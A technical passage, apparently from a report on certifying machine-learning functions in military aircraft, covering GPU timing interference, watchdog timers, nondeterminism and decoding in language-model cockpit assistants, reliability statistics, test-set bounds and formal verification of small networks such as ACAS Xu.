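The GPU appendix in the report by Cima and colleagues explains why Daedalean prefers programmable FPGA chips. A GPU distributes thousands of small tasks among its cores while it runs, which conflicts with the assumption of fixed allocation in AMC 20-193. The manufacturers do not disclose how this scheduling works. One AMD chip loads about 650 kilobytes of microcode that controls scheduling and power, among other things. Even after signing confidentiality agreements, Daedalean could obtain only enough information for a basic safety analysis.

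Some of the variation in execution time comes from the chip itself. GPUs change their clock speed with temperature and voltage. Manufacturers also sell chips with faulty regions disabled, so data may take different routes in two chips of the same model. A worst-case time measured on one may therefore be wrong for the other.

The appendix also gives reasons for optimism. The cores within a group run the same program on different data nearly in step, which should make their timing easier to analyse than the timing of ordinary cores. Engineers could measure a small number of fixed workloads and build a model from the results. Daedalean concludes that meeting AMC 20-193 with a GPU is hard but not infeasible.

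AMC 20-193 exempts interactions between cores linked only by conventional avionics data buses, and these cores can include a GPU controlled by another core. The exemption does not cover links through shared memory. On the Jetson boards, the GPU and the ordinary cores compete for the same memory, so such a design would probably need the full analysis.

Software can reduce the variation. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) describes a GPU that runs its processing loop without waiting for the CPU to start each inference. This reduced the spread of finishing times for three image networks by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, but it did not remove competition for the GPU's own cache and memory.

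Recent products help applicants gather evidence, but none is an approved computer for neural networks. CoreAVI's *Flying into the Future with Safety Critical AI Capabilities* (2023) presents an Intel package with design data, known errors and a guide to AMC 20-193. The processor it covers can reserve cache and memory bandwidth for particular programs, and one version does not slow down when hot. Military Embedded Systems' *Integrated DO-178C multicore certification solution will debut from Rapita, Wind River* reports that Rapita Systems and the software company Wind River announced a product in June 2026 to guide manufacturers through multicore certification. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, wrote in 2026 that the sector was not yet ready to put dedicated accelerators on board.

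### Schedules, partitions and custom accelerators

With static scheduling, engineers decide before release which core runs each layer and in what order. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues generate such a schedule automatically, and the cores wait for each other at fixed points to exchange data. For the part of the network that could run in parallel, they calculated a saving of 46% but measured 31%. The difference came partly from cores waiting until others had read their data.

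Time partitioning gives each program fixed slots on a core. According to Rapita Systems, this is enough to isolate programs on a single-core chip, but on a multicore chip, programs running on different cores can still delay each other. Khelassi and colleagues therefore measure how much the programs in each pair slow each other down and prevent the worst pairs from running at the same time, which leaves some cores idle.

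*MultiVic* (2025) describes a custom processor for neural networks in which the cores cannot delay each other's memory accesses. Each core has its own memory, and a central core moves data between them on a fixed timetable. Crowded wiring on the FPGA limited the design to 16 cores.

*Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler for an open-source FPGA accelerator. The compiler fixes the instructions, their order and the location of the data before release, so only the input changes in flight. Of the 146 operations in the object detector used as a test, the accelerator could run 108. The other 38 stayed on an ordinary processor, whose timing also needs a limit. The test ran in a simulator that checks results but not timing, so the team has yet to show how long the detector takes on a real chip. *Open-source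 Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) points out that an applicant would also have to develop the accelerator's circuits under DO-254, the hardware counterpart of DO-178C.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer starts with each calculation and triggers a prepared response if the result is late. It should run on separate hardware, because interference could delay a timer that depends on the same cores. It must also leave time for the response, so if Function A has 50 milliseconds per image and the response takes 5, the timer must be set to 45 milliseconds.

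The right response depends on the function:

- **Function A** can estimate an aircraft's new position from earlier images. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the aircraft comes 30 metres nearer during one missed image and 120 metres during four. After a set number of misses, the display should show that the detector has failed.
- **Function B**, which recommends responses to threats, should withdraw its old recommendation once it is out of date. A turn that was right two seconds ago may now lead towards the missile.
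- **Function C** should report that it has no answer and send nothing to the wingmen.

A watchdog prevents the aircraft from using a late result, but the aircraft then has no result for that image. If one result in 10,000 is late, Function A loses about seven results per hour at 20 images per second. The safety assessment has to count these losses, especially if heavy computing loads cause several in a row during combat, when the pilot most needs the detector.

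## Random sampling in language-model assistants

A language model can respond on time, with frozen weights and identical rounding, and still produce different replies to the same question. Most chat services deliberately allow this by sampling each token instead of always taking the most probable one. Sampling is optional for Function C, the language model in the example cockpit.

### Temperature, seeds and the choice of a token

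The network first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token gets a larger share of the probability. For a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives:

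| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

To sample, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects the top token, a number between 0.67 and 0.91 selects the next one, and a higher number selects the last. The chance of selecting at least one lower-ranked token grows with the length of the reply. If the top token has a probability of 0.87 at every step, only 19% of 12-token orders will consist entirely of top tokens (0.87¹²). Many of the others would differ only in a synonym, but the draw can also replace "left" with "right".

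Developers use sampling because greedy decoding can make long texts repetitive and because people who ask for a story or a slogan often want several versions, but orders to a drone don't need this variety.

Engineers can remove the randomness by using greedy decoding, or they can keep sampling and record the seed as an input. With sampling, the same question and seed give the same reply, provided the scores are the same. Recording the seed is useful for replaying an incident but less useful for testing, since a test with seed 7 does not show what happens with seed 8. Using seed 7 for every request would make the replies repeatable, but they would still depend on an arbitrary choice of seed. If two requests share one random-number generator, the numbers each receives also depend on which request arrived first.

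### Varying answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give one reply per question, yet commercial services often give several. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. The company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

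The variation came from rounding, which depends on the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab found that it was not caused by the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation, because language-model inference normally uses no atomic additions. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical bit for bit.

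The order of the additions changed because a server processes requests from many users in batches of varying size. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but with a small one the software may split a long sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the rounding. The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always produces the same set of replies. But other users' requests are part of its input, and a user cannot see, control or record them.

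The researchers fixed the problem by making the computation batch-invariant, meaning that the order of additions for one request no longer depends on how many others the server is handling. They had to change three operations that add up many numbers, namely normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). In attention, for example, the software now splits each sum into pieces of a set size, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

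With these changes, all 1,000 replies were identical. The researchers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after they improved the attention step. The improved version took about 60% longer than the ordinary software, although the researchers had made little effort to optimise it.

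Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure such variation from outside. They treat a service set to temperature zero as if it were an ideal system running at a slightly higher temperature. The background temperature is the average of this equivalent temperature over the conditions in which the service runs:

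T_bg = average over I of Tₙ(I)

where I stands for the conditions, such as batch size, hardware and load, and Tₙ(I) is the equivalent temperature under those conditions.

Their main experiment used gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud service. They asked it each of 200 questions 100 times at temperature zero and cut off the replies at 32 tokens. For each question, they calculated the share of replies that matched the most common one. They then ran two small reference models at a range of known temperatures and looked for the temperature that gave the most similar distribution of shares. One reference model gave 0.05 and the other 0.10, so their estimate for gpt-4.1-nano was 0.075. Shorter trials with 30 questions gave 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.

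According to the softmax formula, at a temperature of 0.075 a token scoring 0.1 below the top token has a 21% chance of being chosen if no other token is close. If it scores a full point below, the chance is about one in 600,000. Sampling at this temperature therefore affects only near-ties. The estimates are rough, since the two reference models differed by a factor of two. The 32-token limit can also hide variation. The Feynman replies did not diverge until token 103, so they would have appeared perfectly repeatable under this protocol. The zero for Claude Sonnet 4 applies only to short replies to those 30 questions.

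### What changes on an onboard computer

A fighter cannot depend on a data link to a shared server in combat, so Function C would run on a computer in the aircraft. Most of the variation would then disappear or come under the engineers' control.

| Cause of variation at temperature zero | Shared server | Dedicated onboard computer |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' requests change the batch size | Common | Absent if the computer handles one request at a time |
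| The software divides the text differently or reuses stored results | Possible | Possible unless engineers fix the procedure |
| Processors or software versions differ | Possible from one request to the next | Only between the laboratory and the aircraft, or after an update |
| The provider replaces the model | Possible | Absent, because engineers release a frozen version |

Processing one request at a time has to be a design rule. If the pilot asks about fuel while Function C is drafting an order, ordinary software might process both requests together, and the batch size would vary again. Processing them in turn makes one request wait, but it lets the software use a method tuned for single requests and removes the need for batch-invariant operations.

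Stored results are a less obvious source of rounding differences. To save time, the software keeps intermediate results for the conversation so far and processes only the new text. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the software works through text in blocks of 32 tokens. It needs five blocks to handle 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones separately, but four to handle all 128 together, so the sums are grouped differently. The calculations for the third question in a conversation may therefore round differently when an investigator replays the whole conversation in a single pass. The software can avoid this by arranging stored and new tokens the same way every time.

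### How many times to repeat a test

Where randomness remains, the tester has to run each test case many times. Suppose each run gives a wrong reply with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n correct replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough runs to bring this probability down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

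For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so the tester needs 299 runs without an error. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one error needs 473. For an error rate of 0.1%, the number of error-free runs needed is 2,995. For small error rates p, 3/p is a good approximation of the error-free runs needed. The runs must use different seeds, since repeating a seed would produce the same reply.

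Suppose the test plan for Function C has 500 situations, each with 20 wordings of the pilot's request, for a total of 10,000 cases, and a 12-token order takes 0.6 seconds. With repeatable output, each case needs only one run, and the whole test takes 100 minutes. With sampling, 299 runs of each case take about three weeks. This is practical, especially on several computers, but the result is modest, because an error rate of 1% still means a wrong draft every ten hours on average if the pilot requests ten orders per hour.

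Engineers can sometimes calculate the error rate directly. The network computes a probability for every token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that reply. If only a few thousand replies are possible, software can add up the probabilities of all the wrong ones to get the error rate. Free text has too many possible replies for this to be practical.

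Free text also makes it harder to state the expected result of a test. "Turn left to 270" and "Come left, heading two seven zero" are both correct, so the tester needs a rule for judging whether an output has the right meaning. Greedy decoding helps because it produces only one text per test case, so a person needs to judge each case only once.

### Repeatable mistakes and sensitivity to wording

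Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word instead of drawing one at random, but it doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose the network gives "left" a probability of 0.60 and "right" 0.35. If "right" is correct, sampling at temperature 1 produces "left" in 60% of runs, while greedy decoding produces it every time. If "left" is correct, greedy decoding removes the errors that sampling would make. In both cases the result is repeatable, so a tester who tries that exact question will learn whether the network gets it right.

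However, the pilot may not use the tester's exact words. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models with deterministic decoding on questions about facts and mathematics. They had another model reword each question and discarded rewordings that were too similar to the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed in 92–98% of cases that both versions had the same meaning.

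Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. Individual answers changed much more, but newly wrong answers were partly offset by newly correct ones. On one set of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% both for its answers to the original wording and for its majority answers across all wordings. Yet for 23% of the questions, the two results differed in whether the answer was correct, wrong or missing. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but for 15% of the problems it was right with some wordings and wrong with others. In the worst case, a small model was inconsistent on 47% of the problems.

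Some of these conflicts may come from rewordings that changed the meaning, but a stricter check did not change the conclusions. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step before answering were more consistent. Both are hard to use on an aircraft computer, which has limited memory and only two seconds per order.

Faghih and colleagues also had the models reword the question before answering. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but often by guessing where they had previously declined to answer. A pilot would be worse off using Qwen3 8B with rewording, because its correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% while its wrong ones rose from 48.3% to 76.3%.

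Other studies show why averages are a poor test of this problem. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, compared 262 prompts with reworded versions on four models. It found no statistically reliable shift in the overall rate of the choice under study, and notes that other rewordings could still have an effect. But the overall rate can stay the same while many individual choices change in opposite directions. Averages can also change. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of imagined alien creatures, the mean score of Mistral Large 4 ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of one request. Creative writing is very different from cockpit work, so this result is weak evidence of how much an order would change.

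For Function C, each test case should therefore be one situation worded in many ways, including the clipped phrases pilots use under stress and typical speech-recognition errors. The tester should report the share of situations in which every wording produces an acceptable order, because an average over all wordings would hide a situation in which one common phrase sends the drone the wrong way.

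### Language models as pilot assistants

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both variability and repeated mistakes in a simulated cockpit. They gave 12 models 73 emergency tasks in two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44. The models read instruments and set switches through software commands, while a notional captain flew the aircraft. A run counted as a success only if the model completed every required item without breaking a safety rule from the aircraft's handbook. Each model attempted each task three times at a temperature of 0.2.

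The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs but completed only 53.4% of the tasks in all three runs. Across all models, 30.6% of model-task pairs included both successes and failures. When a model omitted a step, it had often carried out that step in another run, as GPT-5.6-sol had for 88% of the steps it omitted. A single demonstration would have been a poor guide to any of these models. The experiment does not separate sampling from other sources of variation, such as batching.

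Other failures were consistent. On the ten tasks that involved an electrical fire in the Cessna, nine of the 12 models failed in all 30 runs. The handbook requires the vents to stay closed until the fire is out, but some models opened them early to clear the smoke. Similar reasons for departing from the handbook recurred across models from different developers. These reasons sounded plausible as general knowledge but were wrong for that aircraft. Greedy decoding would not correct these errors.

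The models in this test had to recall the procedures from training. An obvious improvement is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches approved documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant of this kind at Stanford University. The assistant combines passages from aircraft manuals and regulations with live flight and weather data from the X-Plane simulator.

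Retrieving a document does not guarantee that a language model's answer will follow it. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) recruited 23 pilots to fly simulated departures from a mountain airport in hot weather. A control group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model connected to the aircraft's manuals, instructional videos and other aviation documents. The other group received short, unprompted alerts from LISA, a program that combined rules and machine learning with past accident reports.

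In one scenario the engine was losing power and the right decision was to abandon the take-off. Every pilot in the control group took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In another, the engine worked but the aircraft could barely climb. All the pilots with LISA cleared the mountains, compared with 36% of the control group. Nine of the 11 control pilots had by then stopped using the language model. The flaps should have been up, but the model gave the other two advice that suits most training aircraft, which confirmed what they already believed. Both lost control and crashed.

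Two crashes are too few to estimate an error rate, and several pilots who did not consult the model crashed as well. LISA also gave warnings without being asked, so the comparison does not isolate a single difference. Still, the flap error shows that a model can contradict the right manual even when it has that manual available.

Tests in real aircraft have begun. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with a retrieval-based assistant on an iPad and once without. The team wanted to measure workload, decision-making and the ability to diagnose confusing failures, and was still analysing the results in January 2026. Manufacturers of combat aircraft disclose less. According to *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam,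 2026), Dassault announced in September 2026 that it had flown two new AI functions in its fighter, but did not explain what they do or how it had tested them.

### Controls for Function C

Function C should draft orders using greedy decoding, with a fixed rule for exact ties. It should process one request at a time and divide the text in a fixed way. The same conversation then produces the same draft on one type of processor, and a passed test remains valid for that conversation. These controls have few drawbacks in the cockpit, but they do not make the draft correct.

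A restricted output format reduces the number of things that can go wrong. At each step, the software chooses only among tokens that fit the format. If an order consists of one of four drones, one of six actions and a heading in whole degrees, there are 4 × 6 × 360 = 8,640 possible orders. A conventional program can check each order the model drafts against rules, such as a ban on headings that lead into closed airspace, and a test program can verify the checker by running it on all 8,640.

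A restricted output format can also hide uncertainty. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.02 to "left", 0.01 to "right" and the remaining 0.97 to words that begin a request for clarification. If the format permits only "left" and "right", the software discards the 0.97 and rescales the other two, so "left" rises to 0.67. The format therefore needs a "request unclear" option, and the test plan needs ambiguous requests for which this is the expected result.

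A correctly formatted command can still be wrong. The cockpit built by Yuan and colleagues rejected commands that did not fit its interface, such as an impossible switch position, but carried out valid commands even when they were unsafe. The researchers allowed this so they could count unsafe actions. An aircraft would need a separate safety check, and even that could not catch a command that names wingman two when the pilot meant wingman three.

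When the pilot asks about a procedure, Function C can show a passage from the approved manual instead of writing an answer. The model selects the passage by its number, and conventional software displays it word for word. This prevents the model from inventing a flap setting, but it can still choose a passage for the wrong failure or aircraft variant. The display should include the passage's title and the conditions in which it applies, so that the pilot has a chance to notice a wrong choice. This control does not suit questions that no single passage answers, such as whether the remaining fuel allows another attack.

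Logging helps with the errors that remain. The recorder should store:

- the pilot's speech and the text that the software recognised
- the conversation, the sensor data and any retrieved passages
- the versions of the model and software, the decoding settings and the seed, if there is one
- the chosen tokens, with the scores of the closest alternatives
- the draft, the pilot's decision and the order that went out

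The scores are useful because a narrow lead shows that a small change in wording or rounding could have reversed the order. The recorder must store the draft itself because a replay on another type of processor may not reproduce it.

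## Behaviour on inputs that were never tested

A detector that runs on fixed hardware, rounds the same way every time and meets every deadline may still miss an aircraft that looks unlike those in its tests. Determinism only ensures that an engineer can reproduce the miss by replaying the image.

Testers can't try every possible input. There are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible greyscale images of just 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. Nearly all of these are noise, but those that show a plausible piece of sky are still far too many to test.

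Conventional programs also have too many inputs to test, but engineers can argue that a test result holds for neighbouring inputs if they take the same path through the code, as in the fuel warning. In a network, the path depends on which units are on. The small warning network with the units Far and Near uses one formula for its score beyond 5 km, another between 2 and 5 km, and another below 2 km. A network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off units. Each test exercises only one combination, and nobody has a list of the rest.

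Gariel and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sensors. Engineers understand the physics of radar well enough to model every step from the transmitted pulse to the detection, so they can analyse it from the bottom up. They can't practically model everything that affects a camera image, such as light and weather, so they have to judge a camera network from the top down, by measuring how well it performs.

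### Generalisation, robustness and distribution shift

An untested input can differ from the development data in several ways, and engineers use separate terms for them:

- **Generalisation** means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. A network that finds 99.9% of aircraft in its training images but only 90% in new images of the same kind generalises poorly.
- **Robustness** means continuing to perform well when something disturbs the input, such as blur, glare, sensor noise or deliberate manipulation.
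- **Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs in service and those in the development data. The mix may change, or entirely new kinds of input may appear.

EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) notes that the agency's guidance uses "robustness" for adverse inputs and "stability" for ordinary ones, while international standards tend to use "robustness" for both. MLEAP was a two-year project on approving machine learning that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA.

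A change in the mix of conditions between testing and flight can be enough to make a good test score misleading. Suppose Function A, the aircraft detector, finds 99% of aircraft by day and 80% at night. If 90% of the test images show daylight, its score is 97.1%. If half the flying is then at night, it finds only 89.5% of aircraft with the same weights.

EASA (2024) gave an example from MLEAP. An Airbus model that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech did very well on Airbus's own recordings, which came from a few French airports, but poorly on public recordings from elsewhere. The project team suspected that the model had adapted too closely to the airports, noise and microphones in its training data.

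A network's output can change suddenly between nearly identical images, so changes too small for a person to notice can cause robustness failures. Researchers can search for such changes. Gariel and colleagues think an attacker could not alter large parts of a camera's view in the airspace they discuss, but they cite an experiment in which researchers caused a network to make an error by altering a physical stop sign. In combat, an opponent chooses the paint, lights and flares of its own aircraft, so Function A has a harder task than a civil detector.

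### What a test score can establish

Let p be a network's true error rate, the share of inputs it would get wrong in service, and let p̂ be the share it gets wrong in a test with n inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

probability of |p̂ − p| ≥ t is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²)

To know the error rate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, a tester sets t to 0.01 and the limit to 0.05. Solving for n gives

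n = ln 40 ÷ (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

If the network gets 2% of these inputs wrong, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate lies between 1% and 3%. Making this estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many inputs, or about 1.8 million.

This bound applies to any frozen network, however large, and nobody has to read its weights. But it depends on four assumptions:

- The test inputs are a random sample of those the network will meet in service.
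- They are independent of each other.
- Engineers chose the network without using them.
- The expected answers are correct.

It is easy to overestimate how independent test images are. At 20 images per second, a camera takes 18,400 images in about 15 minutes, but they may show only three aircraft against the same sky. A network that fails to recognise one of those aircraft may miss it in hundreds of consecutive images. It is safer to count each encounter as one sample, but 18,400 encounters is a very large number to collect. Gariel and colleagues also want the final test images to come from different flights than the development data, preferably collected by an independent party.

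In combat, the weakest assumption is that the inputs are a random sample. An opponent who discovers that Function A misses aircraft approaching out of the sun will approach from that direction. The error rate measured before release then no longer applies.

### The case against testing to one in a billion

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most one in a billion takes about three billion independent trials without an error, according to the 3/p rule. If each trial is one flight hour, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years.

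Counting images instead of hours does not help. At 72,000 images per hour, one failure in a billion hours is a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. The tester would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ independent images.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made the classic argument against such testing. Writing at NASA about conventional software, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected time until a single copy failed was 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected time until the first failure was still 114 years.

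One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which uses the falling failure rate during debugging to predict how reliable a program will become. For one program, such a model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is about

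3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run

At one run per second, the system would fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour if its versions failed independently. If they didn't, the probability could be as high as about 10⁻². Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Testing can reveal shared failures, but it can't show that they are as rare as the target requires, because that would take as long as testing the whole system.

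Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the reliability target or stop trying to demonstrate it by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

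The argument applies to all software, but it matters more for neural networks. The reviews, traceability and code coverage of DO-178C provide much less evidence about a network, so the applicant depends more on test statistics, which cannot show that the target is met.

One reply is that a component need not meet the whole target alone. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, describe the usual procedure, in which safety engineers set a permissible failure probability for each subsystem. Suppose a fighter meets another aircraft on a collision course once in a thousand flight hours. If the radar misses one such aircraft in a thousand, and Function A independently misses one in a thousand, both miss an aircraft on a collision course with a probability of

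10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

To support its share, Function A needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, which is demanding but possible.

The weak point is again the assumption of independence. If heavy rain affects both sensors and Function A misses a tenth of the aircraft that the radar misses, the result is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high. To rule this out by testing, engineers would need about three million encounters, or about 3,000 that the radar had already missed. The case for independence is stronger here than for three programs written from one specification, because radar and cameras rely on different physics. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, advise choosing a design that makes such an analysis feasible, with few interacting components and simple relations between their failures.

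### Why learning-theory bounds are usually too loose

Learning theory offers another way to estimate performance on new inputs, by bounding the gap between a network's error rate on its training data and its true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because the network was chosen to do well on those training examples.

A simple bound treats training as a choice among N possible networks. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most N times the chance for a single network. With 95% confidence, this gives

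gap ≤ √((ln N + ln 40) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of independent training examples. A network with a million weights of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln N is about 5.5 million. With a million training images, the formula limits the gap to 167 percentage points. This is useless, since no error rate can exceed 100%, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

The same formula gives a tighter bound for small networks. The level A runway-alignment network has about 2,300 weights. If engineers stored each weight in 8 bits, the gap would be at most 8 percentage points with a million independent examples and 0.8 with 100 million.

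The bound is loose because it must hold for the worst network that training could have produced, while training usually produces one that generalises much better. More refined bounds partly account for this. The MLEAP team tried several on aviation examples and obtained precise results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. The final report also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so engineers who relied on them could choose the worse network.

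A separate test set avoids this difficulty. If engineers choose the network before they see the test data, Hoeffding's inequality applies without depending on the number of weights. For a large detector, a good test set is therefore more informative than any current learning-theory bound, but the test set still supports claims only about inputs like those it contains.

### MLEAP's findings on data and robustness

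MLEAP used aircraft inspection as a realistic example. Airbus wanted a network to find at least 95% of the damage in photographs of aircraft surfaces. According to EASA's presentation, the network scored only 62% for dents and 41% for lightning strikes, mainly because there were too few images.

The project team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, so experts still had to interpret the results. Engineers would need to know everything that can occur in service, and how often, to measure completeness objectively, and they rarely do.

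Representativeness can also conflict with coverage of rare cases. If one approach in 10,000 comes directly out of the sun, a representative set of 100,000 approaches contains only about ten. Engineers can add more of these so that the network learns to handle them, but the set then no longer matches the mix of real flights. They have to record how they changed the mix and correct for it when they estimate the error rate in service.

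The team tested the robustness of a network that recognises craters in images from a space mission. They used a tool to try to prove that the network's answer would stay the same if each pixel became brighter or darker by up to one level. With the better of two methods, the proof succeeded for 1,212 of 1,312 images, but for only 157 when the team allowed changes of up to two levels. A failed proof does not provide an example of a wrong answer, so the team could not tell whether the network was that fragile or the method was too imprecise.

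### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification covers every input in a chosen range, including those that nobody tests. The small warning network gives no warning at very short range, and it is simple enough to show by hand how a verifier would find this fault:

Far = max(0, 5 − x)

Near = max(0, 2 − x)

score = Far − 3 × Near

The program warns the pilot if the score is above zero. Suppose we want to prove that the pilot gets a warning at every distance x from 0 to 4 km.

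1. **Calculate the range of each unit.** Between 0 and 4 km, Far lies between 1 and 5, and Near lies between 0 and 2.
2. **Combine the ranges.** The score can't be lower than 1 − 3 × 2 = −5 or higher than 5 − 3 × 0 = 5. This proves nothing, because the range includes negative scores. The estimate of −5 is also too pessimistic, since it combines the value of Far at 4 km with the value of Near at 0 km.
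3. **Split the problem where a unit switches.** Near switches off at 2 km. From 2 to 4 km, Near is 0 and the score is 5 − x, which is at least 1. The property therefore holds for this part.
4. **Check the other part.** From 0 to 2 km, both units are on, and the score is (5 − x) − 3 × (2 − x) = 2x − 1. At 0 km it is −1, so the property is false.
5. **Confirm the counterexample.** At x = 0, the network calculates Far = 5, Near = 2 and a score of −1. The warning stays off.

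If engineers change the −3 to −2, the score from 0 to 2 km becomes x + 1, which is at least 1, and the score from 2 to 4 km stays the same. The property then holds for every distance from 0 to 4 km. The engineers can make this change without deciding what Near was for.

Automatic verifiers follow the same procedure on a larger scale. Splitting on every unit of a 300-unit network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, so verifiers need estimates good enough to settle most cases without further splitting. The best verifiers track how each unit depends on the inputs, which avoids much of the pessimism in step 2. They split only where the estimate is still inconclusive, and use GPUs to handle many cases at once.

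### ACAS Xu and larger networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones that recommends turns. It looks up its advice in large tables, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the tables and save memory. Each network receives five numbers about the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five possible recommendations. The recommendation with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

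Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The first verifiers took between seconds and days for each check and did not finish some.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools completed all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. A counterexample gives engineers an exact situation to examine, but it does not necessarily mean a collision, because a property can be stricter than safety requires. The proofs cover only the situations described by the ten properties, so a network could pass all its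 checks and still give bad advice in other situations.

The competition also shows how verifiers cope with larger networks:

| Networks | Size of input | Checks | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 numbers | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Series of sensor readings | 62 | 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes, 19 or 21 layers | 32 × 32 pixels | 200 | 80% |
| Photographs in 200 classes, 19 layers | 64 × 64 pixels | 200 | 89% |
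| Photographs, networks trained to be easier to verify | 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels | 60 | 63% |

The photograph checks were deliberately chosen to be hard, so verifiers would settle a larger share of ordinary checks. But each check covers only small changes to a single photograph, and a 12-megapixel camera image has nearly 3,000 times as many pixels as the largest of these photographs. The competition's object detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its creators replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The competition's image transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have only two or three layers. Verifiers are therefore far from handling a full-size Function A or Function C.

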